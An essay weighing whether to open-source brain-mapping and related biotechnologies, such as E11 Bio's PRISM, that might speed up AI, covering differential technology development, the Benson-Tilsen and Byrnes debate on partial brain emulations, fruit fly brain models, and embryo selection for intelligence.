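# Whether to Open-Source a Biotechnology That Could Speed Up Dangerous AI

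## The decision and the ideas behind it

Open-sourcing a biotechnology means publishing its code, data, methods or designs so that anyone may use and change them. Biologists often do this, usually with good reason, because it lets other laboratories check the work, build on it and avoid paying to invent the same thing again. But a few biotechnologies, most of them related to the brain, might help someone build more powerful AI sooner, and many people who study AI think that sooner is more dangerous. When deciding whether to release such a technology, its developer has to weigh that possibility, and the fact that a release gives away something it could have sold.

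Suppose a laboratory has found a much cheaper way to map brain tissue. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The laboratory can publish the method, but then any hospital, university or AI company can use it, and nobody can withdraw it. It can sell the method, or a mapping service, and keep some control over who the customers are. It can offer managed access, letting approved users work with the technology under conditions that it can enforce or withdraw. Or it can drop the project, in which case medicine loses whatever researchers would have learned from the maps, and another group could still find the method.

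In a real case close to this one, E11 Bio, a philanthropically funded non-profit, announced a brain-mapping technology named PRISM in December 2024 and released it ten months later. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, presented it as a step towards treating brain disorders, simulating brain circuits and making more human-like AI. PRISM is meant to cut the cost of tracing neurons through microscope images, where software makes so many mistakes that people must correct it by hand. According to Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, one recent project needed years of work and over a million manual fixes to trace about 1,500 mouse neurons, which implies that a whole mouse brain would cost tens of billions of dollars. They see a path to costs a hundred times lower, but that is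 still a hope. In the pilot, software could follow a labelled neuron eight times as far before going wrong, in a block of tissue roughly one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain.

E11 Bio published anyway, and gave "safer" AI as one of its reasons. Others see a reason to hold back on the same kind of research.

### What there is to open

In PRISM, viruses carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into a mouse's brain, and each neuron takes up a random combination that serves as its barcode. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells it fivefold, so that fine detail is visible under a light microscope, then stain and photograph it in seven rounds. Software reads the barcodes to tell neurons apart. Eighteen proteins allow 262,143 (2^18 − 1) combinations, and in the pilot 80% of cells had a unique one.

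E11 Bio released the parts of PRISM on different terms, which its *PRISM Technology* sets out. The preprint, which contains the laboratory protocols, is licensed for non-commercial use. The licence for the image data and the main software library lets anyone, including companies, use them if they give credit and share their adaptations on the same terms. The DNA is available only to non-commercial laboratories, through the repository Addgene. So E11 Bio open-sourced PRISM's software and data, but not all of PRISM. The preprint's licence doesn't stop companies from following the protocols, because copyright covers the text and figures but not the procedure they describe. A patent, if there is one, could restrict use of the procedure. Addgene's *E11 Bio PRISM Collection* notes that researchers can also use individual components separately, for purposes other than mapping.

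Other biotechnologies can include cell lines, hardware designs and patent rights. A cell line is a living culture, which a recipient cannot download and has to keep alive. A hardware design gives instructions for building a microscope or a chip that holds cells. A patent makes an invention public in exchange for a temporary monopoly, as Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development*, so anyone can read how the invention works but needs permission to use it. A developer can therefore publish a method and still control its commercial use, or give up the patent rights as well.

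A published protocol also doesn't give a laboratory the skills and equipment to carry it out. *Imaging Expanded Mouse Brains on the ExA-SPIM* (Wulf, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) permits unrestricted use of its protocol with credit, but the instructions are for one particular light-sheet microscope, and a laboratory without it cannot simply follow them. Access to electron microscopy is even more limited, though the technique is no secret. Davi Bock's laboratory used it to take the 21 million images behind the complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly brain, which appeared in 2024, and The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes Bock building a pipeline to run it for researchers who have no access to it. E11 Bio tried to reduce this barrier by designing PRISM for any laboratory with a fluorescence microscope, but somebody there still has to inject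 the viruses, get the gel chemistry right and keep the tissue usable through seven rounds of staining.

The gap offers only limited reassurance about AI, because it holds back small laboratories most, and large AI companies have money and expertise. Google, for example, already maps brains. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports that in September 2026 the company and its partners at the Janelia research campus published a map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date.

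Open-sourcing a method also differs from open access to a treatment, which means letting anyone receive it. The distinction matters most for human intelligence amplification (HIA), any method that makes living or future people substantially more intelligent. The essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that such a method would be open to everyone, on the grounds that restricting it to people of good character would be largely infeasible and morally fraught. On this view, the case for general access is strongest for reprogenetics, the selection or editing of embryos, eggs or sperm to influence a future child's traits. Companies already sell an early form of it, embryo screening for disease risk, and the public has a fair claim to equal access once the expensive early stages are over.

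None of that obliges anyone to publish anything. A clinic could treat everybody who asked and keep its genetic predictor secret, and a university could publish a predictor that no clinic offers. Open access affects how many people receive the treatment. Open release affects how many groups can make it, copy it or change it. (Publishers also use "open access" for papers that anyone may read without paying, which is a different matter again.)

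### Why the speed of AI matters

The usual worry about speed is that capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) before alignment research is ready for it. AGI is an AI able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and its methods are still imperfect. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) hopes that AGI comes later because that would leave more time for alignment research. Byrnes also considers other things that might change if AGI came later, such as geopolitics, computer security and the price of chips, but finds none of them a strong reason to prefer AGI sooner or later.

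Law and public debate also need time, which clever people cannot easily shorten. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists what delays AI regulation: the work of explaining the danger, the time people need to absorb it, lobbying, and policymakers' other priorities. A breakthrough in AI methods does not reduce any of these delays.

Heads of AI companies now share this worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that prevention can keep up.

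The ideal length of a delay is less clear. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes step risk, which comes with the arrival of a new technology, from state risk, which builds up each year the world stays as it is. AI probably carries the largest step risk of any technology, so another year of preparation may well lower the total risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, but hundreds of years probably would not. If one more year of alignment research cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by *a*, and the chance of a catastrophe from something else that year, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, is *b*, then waiting lowers the total risk as long as *a* is larger than *b*. If alignment research has diminishing returns, *a* shrinks every year, and at some point waiting no longer lowers the total risk.

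Other people think that even short delays would do too much harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, which very advanced AI might greatly postpone. In Bostrom's models, which account for safety progress, discounting of the future and differences in quality of life, going ahead is often the better choice even when the probability of catastrophe is high, with a brief pause late in development. This result depends heavily on counting only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also gives weight to the generations that extinction would rule out will want considerably more caution than these results support. The medical argument still has force, and Amodei, who asks for a slower pace, expects that AI could cure most major diseases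 within five to ten years.

Some people think the danger is overstated. Amodei mentions that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of hype and "doomerism." A developer who agrees with these critics can treat faster AI as a benefit, or ignore it, and needs to think only about patients, science and money.

The disagreement among all these people is about the value of AI acceleration, which is how much sooner a given level of AI capability arrives with an action than without it. If another laboratory would have published the same brain-mapping method six months later, releasing it now accelerates AI by at most six months, however important the method is. The number of months is not the only thing that matters. The follow-up essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the people who build it and the societies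 that govern it. If so, bringing AI forward for one careful company is different from bringing it forward for everybody at once, as open release does.

### Dual use and the order of inventions

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In biology, the term usually brings pathogens to mind, because a technique that helps to design a vaccine might also help to design a weapon. The harm in such cases comes from someone who misuses the technique or has an accident with it, so it makes sense to ask who wants it and why. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) draws lessons for robotics from how biologists have handled dual use. It treats openness as a continuum and suggests, as one option between fully open and fully closed, a "know your customer" rule that gives access only to trusted researchers and organisations who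 accept specific terms.

The worry about a brain map is that it could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Screening customers for bad intent would not prevent this, because an AI company that learns something useful from a connectome has broken no rule and means no harm. It may be a respected partner in the medical research. Any damage would come from ordinary good science, through many small steps by many contributors, and nobody could tell afterwards which step mattered. A developer can still attach conditions on use, but they would have to cover AI development itself, whatever the user's intentions.

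If screening users works poorly, an alternative is to influence which technologies come first. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, whose example from biology was to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, model their approach on climate policy, where developing low-emission energy early limits the harm from fossil fuels.

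Sandberg argues for influencing the timing of technologies instead of trying to ban them. Attempts at bans, from margarine in Canada to strong encryption in the United States, have a mixed record, and none has been completely effective. If people will eventually build everything important that they can, they can still influence the order, which can matter enormously. For example, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccination had to come after long-range sea voyages. If it had come first, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics.

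Deciding which technologies are protective is difficult. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI, and others call them "obviously" offensive, because a company or government might use them to control people. Opinion also changes over time. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it might help the world survive nanotechnology, but few people today would include it.

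People disagree about brain mapping in just this way. Byrnes applies the principle to connectomics and supports it, expecting the maps to reveal more about the brain's motives and social instincts than about how it learns. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne call for public funding of open maps of five small mammals' brains, chosen for their contrasting social instincts, to guide the design of better-behaved AI. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a 2024 meeting in Berkeley where some sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders explored a bolder plan to speed up neurotechnology enough that human-like software with human values exists before unaligned AGI does. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues against such research on the grounds that AI developers would use partial emulations of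 the brain long before anyone completed a whole one, though it tentatively allows that connectomics may be an exception.

Whoever turns out to be right about brain maps, publishing a method makes it available to everyone, not only to alignment researchers. An open release is therefore protective only if the technology does more for AI safety than for AI capability. That depends on how the biology would reach AI, which could happen in three ways. Brain maps and brain emulations could give AI developers methods copied from the brain. Raising human intelligence could give AI research more people able to solve its hardest problems. Living neurons, grown in a dish and wired to electronics, could do some of the computing.

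## Brain maps and brain emulation as a source of AI methods

For brain tissue to speed up AI, researchers have to map the tissue, build a working model from the map, and turn the model into a method that AI developers can use. Researchers can already map small brains and build crude models from the maps. AI developers have borrowed ideas from the brain a few times, though none of the well-known cases began with a complete map. The most ambitious goal is whole brain emulation (WBE), a computer program that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as its owner would. Most of the worry is about what researchers would learn before finishing one.

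### From tissue to method

Mapping starts with dead tissue, which technicians cut into slices about 30 nanometres thick for electron microscopy. The images show the shape of each neuron and each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, but little of their chemistry. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the timing and uses of emulation, points out that different receptor proteins look the same under an electron microscope, so the images alone cannot show which molecules a synapse uses. With expansion microscopy, the gel technique behind PRISM, researchers can also stain the tissue for four to six kinds of molecule at a time, or up to twenty over several rounds.

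A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, the finished wiring diagram would fill only about two petabytes, while the raw images behind it would take up some 500,000 times as much. But the diagram would leave out the glial cells that surround neurons, chemical signals that spread outside the synapses, the receptors for those signals, and any information cells store by switching genes on and off, all of which may matter.

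A brain map is comparable to the file of weights in an artificial neural network. To run it, a modeller also needs the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change with experience. Neurons respond within milliseconds, and biophysicists have tested the equations for these responses for decades. Changes with experience are much harder to model. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and appear or vanish over days and weeks, through molecular machinery that nobody can yet simulate adequately. Researchers also cannot watch these changes in detail in an intact brain, because imaging at that resolution destroys the tissue and so shows each synapse only once.

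Most models therefore freeze the connections at the values in the map. A frozen human emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form memories. Approximate rules for how the connections change might not be good enough either. Benzodiazepines and lack of sleep impair memory formation, whereas patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would resemble a person on a long course of drugs, recognisable but altered.

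The roundworm *C. elegans* is the standard example of why a wiring map may not be enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had a map of the connections between its roughly 300 neurons for nearly forty years, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation. The most advanced attempt, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement with connections that do not change.

To fill in the missing rules, modellers usually record neurons in a living animal and fit the model to the recordings. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey based on more than a year of interviews and data collection, identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better emulations, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody has yet recorded a full brain at single-cell resolution in any species. Some researchers hope to infer function from structure instead. Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that the size of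 a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, but modellers need to know more than synaptic strength.

A more direct approach would be to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, preserve them at set times and measure their molecular state. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many it would take to determine the rules.

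A working brain emulation would make a very poor AI product. Emulating a human brain at up to a few times human speed would take something like 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips, and a 2024 simulation of 86 billion highly simplified neurons, on 14,000 chips, ran at about 1/120 of real time. An AI developer would want a principle that works without the biology, such as a rule for learning from few examples. Finding one means working out which features of the model produce the useful abilities and which only keep cells alive or make up for the slowness of chemistry. An emulation could make that easier, because researchers can delete parts of it and see what breaks, but they would still have to do the analysis.

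### The case against emulation research

In a 2026 post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects to the research that would lead to emulations, but not to emulations themselves. Benson-Tilsen thinks a true human emulation would be worth its considerable risks because it would begin with human values, could make itself more intelligent, and might then prevent a catastrophe from unaligned AI.

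Research on brain mapping and emulation advances piecemeal. Some brain regions are easier for instruments to reach than others, and brain processes differ in speed, rarity and how well scientists understand them. Scanners gradually get cheaper and sharper. No real project goes without brain data for 95% of its life and then gets everything at once. Researchers will have some of the brain's workings in a computer long before they have all of them.

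Benson-Tilsen calls these intermediate results partial brain emulations (PBEs). A PBE is a program that reproduces some of what makes a brain intelligent, or the knowledge needed to write such a program. A PBE doesn't have to talk or think. A simulation of a single neuron that stays very accurate over long runs would count, because someone could copy it, connect the copies and train the resulting network.

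AI developers are well placed to do that because they have the staff, money and software to find uses for any new component. At least two well-funded groups, Flourish and Astera Neuro, are already looking for the brain's core algorithms. Benson-Tilsen compares this with AI safety research, in which people studied how advanced AI works in order to make it safe, published their findings, and, in Benson-Tilsen's view, mostly helped to build it sooner.

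Teams building brain emulations are also likely to use machine learning where knowledge of the biology is missing. If nobody has measured how a certain kind of neuron changes over an hour, a team can put in an adjustable component and train the whole system until it performs well. Benson-Tilsen thinks this adds ability faster than it adds human likeness, because it is much easier to find a mechanism that works than the one humans have, and easier to score a system for usefulness than for being humane. The result might pass for a particular person for thirty seconds and then drift, as its invented learning rules changed it in ways no human mind would change. It would be more capable than the partial emulation the team began with but less human on average, and AI developers would have seen how to make it.

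This leads to the claim that emulation research does harm until it almost fully succeeds. Solving nearly all the problems would be excellent, but solving between about 5% and 95% of them would be bad, because AI developers could use the partial results before anyone had a trustworthy digital person as a counterweight. The percentages are only illustrative, but on this view the harm grows with progress until the research is close to success. That matters to anyone who funds or publishes this work, because a project that makes good progress and then stalls would do more damage than one that fails early.

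In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the related point that a push for emulation might first produce AI built on half-understood brain mechanisms, which could be more dangerous than either an emulation or AI designed from scratch. Benson-Tilsen adds an account of how this would happen and replies to several proposals for avoiding it.

One proposal is to leave out the slow processes of learning, which hold the dangerous algorithms, and copy only the fast electrical signals. Benson-Tilsen replies that such an emulation could not learn or form new concepts. A person who lasts for one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model, and the world already has those. Another is to copy blindly, recording every atom and understanding nothing. This is coherent in theory, but a team that could copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, and so could anyone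 who learned its technique. (Benson-Tilsen doubts that a team could keep the technique secret for as long as the work would take.)

People have also suggested starting with emulations of flies and mice, which are no threat to anybody. Benson-Tilsen worries that someone else could take the emulated mouse, multiply its cortex many times over and train it like any other AI. If that did not produce something formidable, the same method might work with a later emulation of a monkey or chimpanzee.

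The argument applies to research that aims at emulation and makes serious progress. Benson-Tilsen, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, does not expect ordinary neuroscience to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, and accepts that they may be harder to exploit than assumed in the essay. The argument depends heavily on how easily they can be exploited. A component copied from a brain might work only alongside the rest of the brain, or might do nothing that AI developers have not already achieved in other ways.

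### Learning and steering

Byrnes advocates brain mapping but agrees with much of this. Well before the exchange with Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes had argued that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also build AGI without emulating anybody, and that someone would build AGI first. In *I think you’re overly confident that WBE would be irrelevant*, Byrnes rates emulation before AGI as very unlikely even with targeted funding. The disagreement is over whether making better maps counts as part of the dangerous work.

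Byrnes's case rests on a theory that divides the brain into parts that run large-scale learning algorithms and parts that don't. The first group is the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum. The second, the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, the core of our innate drives, from hunger and loneliness to whatever makes people care about one another. In terms of reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the Steering Subsystem determines which things are rewarding, and the cortex gets better at obtaining them.

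A developer building a brain-like AGI would need the brain's learning algorithm but could leave out loneliness and compassion, whereas making that AGI treat people well would require knowing how compassion works. Byrnes therefore hopes that scientists will understand the Steering Subsystem first and the cortex much later. If they understand the cortex first, people will have algorithms capable of AGI and no idea how to give them decent motives. Research is currently heading towards that outcome, because almost all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and the brain regions that work with it.

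Byrnes expects better maps to help correct this, partly because they would reveal little about how the brain learns. A connectome of the cortex shows the connections an animal ended up with after a lifetime of learning, but only indirectly how learning produced them. Someone who decoded it perfectly might find out what the animal knew. But language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, and Byrnes thinks the dangerous secret is how a brain works out something new.

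The cortex is also well studied already. Scientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex alone. The public MICrONS dataset covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 500 million synapses and the recorded activity of more than 70,000 neurons. Modellers most want this combination of wiring and activity from the same piece of tissue. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform algorithm throughout, so a small sample can reveal most of what the whole cortex would. A map of the whole brain would add more cortex, but probably not much new information about how cortex learns.

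The Steering Subsystem, by contrast, has no uniform design. Byrnes describes it as a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job. Specialist laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate they would need centuries to cover them all. They have concentrated on groups that bear on disease, such as the hunger circuits, which are well known because of obesity. Cheap connectomes would show researchers which groups to study next, though they would not replace the laboratory work. Human connectomes would be the most useful because, Byrnes suspects, human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

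Byrnes is also less worried than Benson-Tilsen about people who might copy a brain and run it without understanding it. The 1972 video game *Pong* originally ran on a handful of simple circuits. Even the fastest modern computer can't simulate those circuits transistor by transistor in real time, but any phone can run a program that plays the same game. He argues that a brain simulated in comparable detail would be hopelessly slow, so making a useful copy requires understanding the brain's logic. Byrnes makes a longer case in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*.

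Randal Koene, a long-standing advocate of emulation, draws nearly the opposite lesson from computer chips. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports his comparison of studying the brain's high-level functions to reverse-engineering a processor "from the observation of five cherry-picked programs" that run on it. Koene sees this as a reason to copy the brain's low-level structure. *Pong* should still worry a developer who hopes to get useful AI from a copy that nobody understands.

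The snapshot argument is the strongest part of Byrnes's reply, but it weakens as maps get cheaper. One connectome shows a scientist a single outcome of learning. By comparing a thousand, from animals of different ages and stages of training, a scientist could begin to infer the rules that produced the differences between them. E11 Bio's protocols work wherever a researcher injects the viruses, not only in the hypothalamus, and most researchers who use them will be interested in the cortex, for the same reasons their colleagues are now. The division into learning and steering is also Byrnes's own theory, which is well argued but far from settled.

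### Where the two still disagree

In the discussion under the essay, Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes moved slightly closer to agreement. Benson-Tilsen conceded that the essay isn't really about projects that only make maps, and that if MICrONS is already good, that counts in favour of Byrnes's view. The human cortex might still differ from the mouse's in ways that would give AI developers new ideas. When a reader asked about mapping projects meant specifically for alignment, Benson-Tilsen replied that publishing a connectome would probably make it significantly easier for someone else to build a partial emulation. Byrnes answered that the cortex is the part of a mouse that matters for intelligence, and could not think of anything useful that a complete map would add there.

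Much of the remaining discussion was about how far to trust arguments that safety research justifies speeding up AI slightly. Benson-Tilsen has seen many people accept that trade with bad results, and has seen funders fail to tell in advance which projects would turn out badly. Benson-Tilsen thinks a worthwhile project probably exists, but that if nobody can identify it, it is better not to make the trade. Byrnes thinks this goes too far. In Byrnes's view, speeding up AI should count heavily against a project, but large enough benefits could outweigh it, and a bad record is a reason to examine each argument harder, not to ignore it. Byrnes pointed out that a strict enough standard would rule out Benson-Tilsen's own published work in mathematical logic. Benson-Tilsen agreed and said the work probably should not have been published.

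They also disagree about whether research can be both safe to publish and useful. Byrnes points out that people can build AGI without learning where human kindness comes from, so AI developers mostly ignore the subject, and it will not progress unless somebody pushes for it. Benson-Tilsen thinks the research will fail because it is separate from the work of building AGI. He argues that anyone who avoids the core of how intelligence works will not learn what it means for a mind that can rewrite itself to have values, and so will not learn how to make such a mind safe.

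Finally, they disagree about how far away AGI is. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is probably more than twenty years away, and that norms, treaties and social stigma could delay it further. Benson-Tilsen would not shorten a thirty-year pause to twenty-eight years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten, though these numbers are rough and meant only to show the reasoning. Byrnes puts the chance that AGI takes more than twenty years at somewhat under half, and sees no realistic way to stop basic AI research worldwide. If so, people will have to solve alignment eventually, and the work has to begin now because a bare human connectome might take until 2040 or 2050.

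The discussion ended there. Someone who accepts Byrnes's account of the cortex but shares Benson-Tilsen's view of time could still reasonably oppose open maps, because speeding up AI even slightly does some harm and the benefit to alignment is uncertain. Someone who expects AGI soon has less to lose from faster neuroscience, but is also less likely to see a human connectome in time for it to help.

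### What the fly models can do

The fruit fly is the best available test of how much researchers can learn from a brain map, because it is the most complex animal with both a complete brain map and working models based on that map. *Nature* published two of these models in 2024, and Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how they work.

Shiu and colleagues began with the wiring of about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. They modelled each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. To decide whether each connection excites or inhibits, they used software that had predicted from microscope images which chemical each neuron releases. Although they did not train the model on behaviour, activating the neurons that taste sugar also activated those that drive feeding, and stimulating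 the touch sensors on the antennae activated the neurons that trigger grooming. So a wiring diagram and a very crude model of a neuron are enough to recover some of the paths from sensation to action.

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model included 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons. The map gave them the connections but not all the properties of the cells, so they trained the unknown values until the network could perform a visual task. The trained model then predicted the activity of neurons across the motion system.

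This is the gap-filling that worries Benson-Tilsen, but here it seems to have made the model both more capable and more like a fly. The map ruled out most of the wrong solutions, and the experimenters had a good idea of what the circuit was for. Neither is true of the parts of a human brain that handle abstract thought, so the result does not refute Benson-Tilsen's claim. It does show that training can make a model more like the brain it is based on when enough is known about the biology to constrain the training.

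Neither model learns from experience as a fly does. Shiu and colleagues left learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger out of their model, and the visual model's developers trained it using a process that has no counterpart in the fly. An AI developer could study all of both programs without discovering how a fly forms a memory. This fits Byrnes's prediction that a brain map reveals the products of learning more readily than the learning process.

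In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company working on brain emulation, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. Millions of people watched it, and the company's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. In a more modest technical account published soon afterwards, Eon explained that it had joined existing brain models to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and the activity of a few output neurons becomes commands for the body.

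A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain. Eon's version uses only a few of them, such as one type for forward speed and two for steering, and the team chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body. The walking came from controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies. The visual model is connected, but Eon calls its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely influences what the fly does.

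The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that most of the fly-like behaviour came from the simulated body rather than the brain model. If the body can already walk and groom, the brain model only has to switch those routines on and off, and even a random signal could produce fly-like behaviour. The arena was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation, which works on ways of testing emulations, wants the model's internal activity compared with that of a living fly, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Eon itself warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

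The demonstration is weak evidence that anyone is close to emulating an animal, but it supports part of Benson-Tilsen's argument. The engineers used trained parts to fill gaps in the biology, and the most impressive behaviour came from those parts rather than from the brain. The demonstration doesn't show AI benefiting in return. The fly walked because of standard machine learning, which nothing from its brain improved.

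*State of Brain Emulation 2025* finds it increasingly plausible that researchers could capture every relevant aspect of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a small fish's, and that emulations of such animals could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute estimates three to eight years for the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and physical limits will probably prevent anyone from recording its whole brain at once, so modellers will have to extrapolate from samples. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation* project, guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s, though he allows that the human one could take twenty to fifty years longer.

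If that is roughly right, partial emulations will exist for decades before a whole human one, as Benson-Tilsen expects, and each will depend on guesswork or training to fill the gaps. People in the field also want AI to benefit from their work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says scientists could use an emulation to "reverse-engineer evolution's solutions to hard computational problems", and the Allen Institute mentions AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy. The best evidence on whether they would succeed is what has happened before.

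### What AI has taken from the brain

Neuroscientists tend to think that their field has contributed a great deal to AI. *The Computational Lens* (2023) gives the usual examples. The perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, imitated neurons. The convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image, took its main idea from the primate visual system. Reinforcement learning drew on studies of how animals learn, and ideas about attention and memory influenced later designs. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) goes further, crediting breakthroughs in neuroscience with enabling a large part of the progress in deep learning.

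*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reaches a much lower estimate by asking whether each advance needed the neuroscience. Of twenty major innovations in deep learning, it finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the original idea of a neural network (1958) and the convolutional network (1989). It finds a weak connection for five more, including attention and temporal-difference learning, which learns from the gap between successive predictions. It finds no connection for the other thirteen, which include backpropagation, the method that trains almost every modern network, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

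Even some of the famous cases of neuroscience inspiring AI look doubtful. Temporal-difference learning came from psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found a matching signal in the brain's dopamine cells nearly a decade later. Convolutional networks reuse the same connection weights across an image, which real neurons cannot do. Gershman argues in a 2024 paper, which the essay cites, that in the standard examples ideas have mostly moved from AI to neuroscience.

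The reviews and the essay disagree less than they seem to, because the reviews cover work that neuroscience inspired, which is easy to find, while the essay considers only whether AI needed neuroscience. Both find the clearest influence in AI's early years. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which argues strongly for closer ties between the fields, admits that most AI engineers know little of this history and that NeurIPS, a leading conference that once served both fields, has turned almost entirely to machine learning. It also addresses the familiar remark that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. It replies that the pioneers of flight did study birds, and that airliners aren't expected to match birds, whereas many AI researchers do want to match human intelligence.

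The early successes did not depend on brain maps. The idea behind convolutional networks came from research on the primate visual system, and nobody yet has a full wiring diagram of a primate brain. The research helped because it provided a simple principle that an engineer could write down. *The brain as a blueprint* names some recent findings that AI developers have yet to exploit, such as a form of plasticity that links events several seconds apart, the small circuits formed by inhibitory neurons, and computation with brain rhythms. Most of these concern how neurons change or behave over time, which a static map captures poorly.

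*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses the record to estimate by how much emulation funding would speed up AI. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of current AI progress and that the relevant kinds of neuroscience receive $1–2 billion a year. An extra $100 million for emulation research would then add about 7% to a year's relevant neuroscience, speeding up AI by 0.07 × 0.03 = 0.0021 years, or roughly 0.8 days. The estimate ranges from a few hours under stricter assumptions to four days under more generous ones.

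The calculation is rough, and its author drafted the appendix that contains it largely with an AI model. Its main weakness is that it assumes insight arrives steadily, in proportion to spending. The author also tries assuming a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience makes a discovery that brings AI forward by five years, which makes the expected contribution one year in ten, or 10%. The generous figure comes from this estimate, and it still brings AI forward by only days, because $100 million buys a small share of the field.

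Benson-Tilsen would not accept that the money buys an average share, because emulation research aims directly at the mechanisms that make brains intelligent and has to find them to succeed. Benson-Tilsen thinks little has transferred to AI so far because neuroscience has not yet discovered much that AI could use. This view is hard to test in advance. The estimate of a day is a fair guess for a typical project, including one that makes better maps, but it would be wrong to treat it as an upper limit. If a laboratory worked out how synapses in the cortex change as an animal learns, the average would not help predict the effect of publishing that, and Byrnes's reassurance about maps would not apply.

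## Raising human intelligence as a way of speeding AI research

Human intelligence amplification might also speed up AI by producing more people clever enough to make the necessary discoveries, even if it taught AI developers nothing about the brain. Benson-Tilsen opposes brain emulation research because AI developers would exploit it, but he works on amplification and wants others to fund it. He believes that cleverer people would be better at avoiding an AI catastrophe, though he has also compiled a long list of reasons they might bring one closer.

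### What the methods can do

Parents can already buy a weak form of amplification. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A company can read the DNA of each one and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. Their expected gain depends on how many embryos they have and how good the score is:

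gain in IQ points ≈ 15 × *r* × 0.71 × *m*

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *r* is the correlation between the score and intelligence once family background is set aside. The 0.71 is the square root of a half, because the genetic variance among siblings is half that of the whole population. *m* is how many standard deviations above average the best of several random draws tends to be. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each additional embryo soon adds little.

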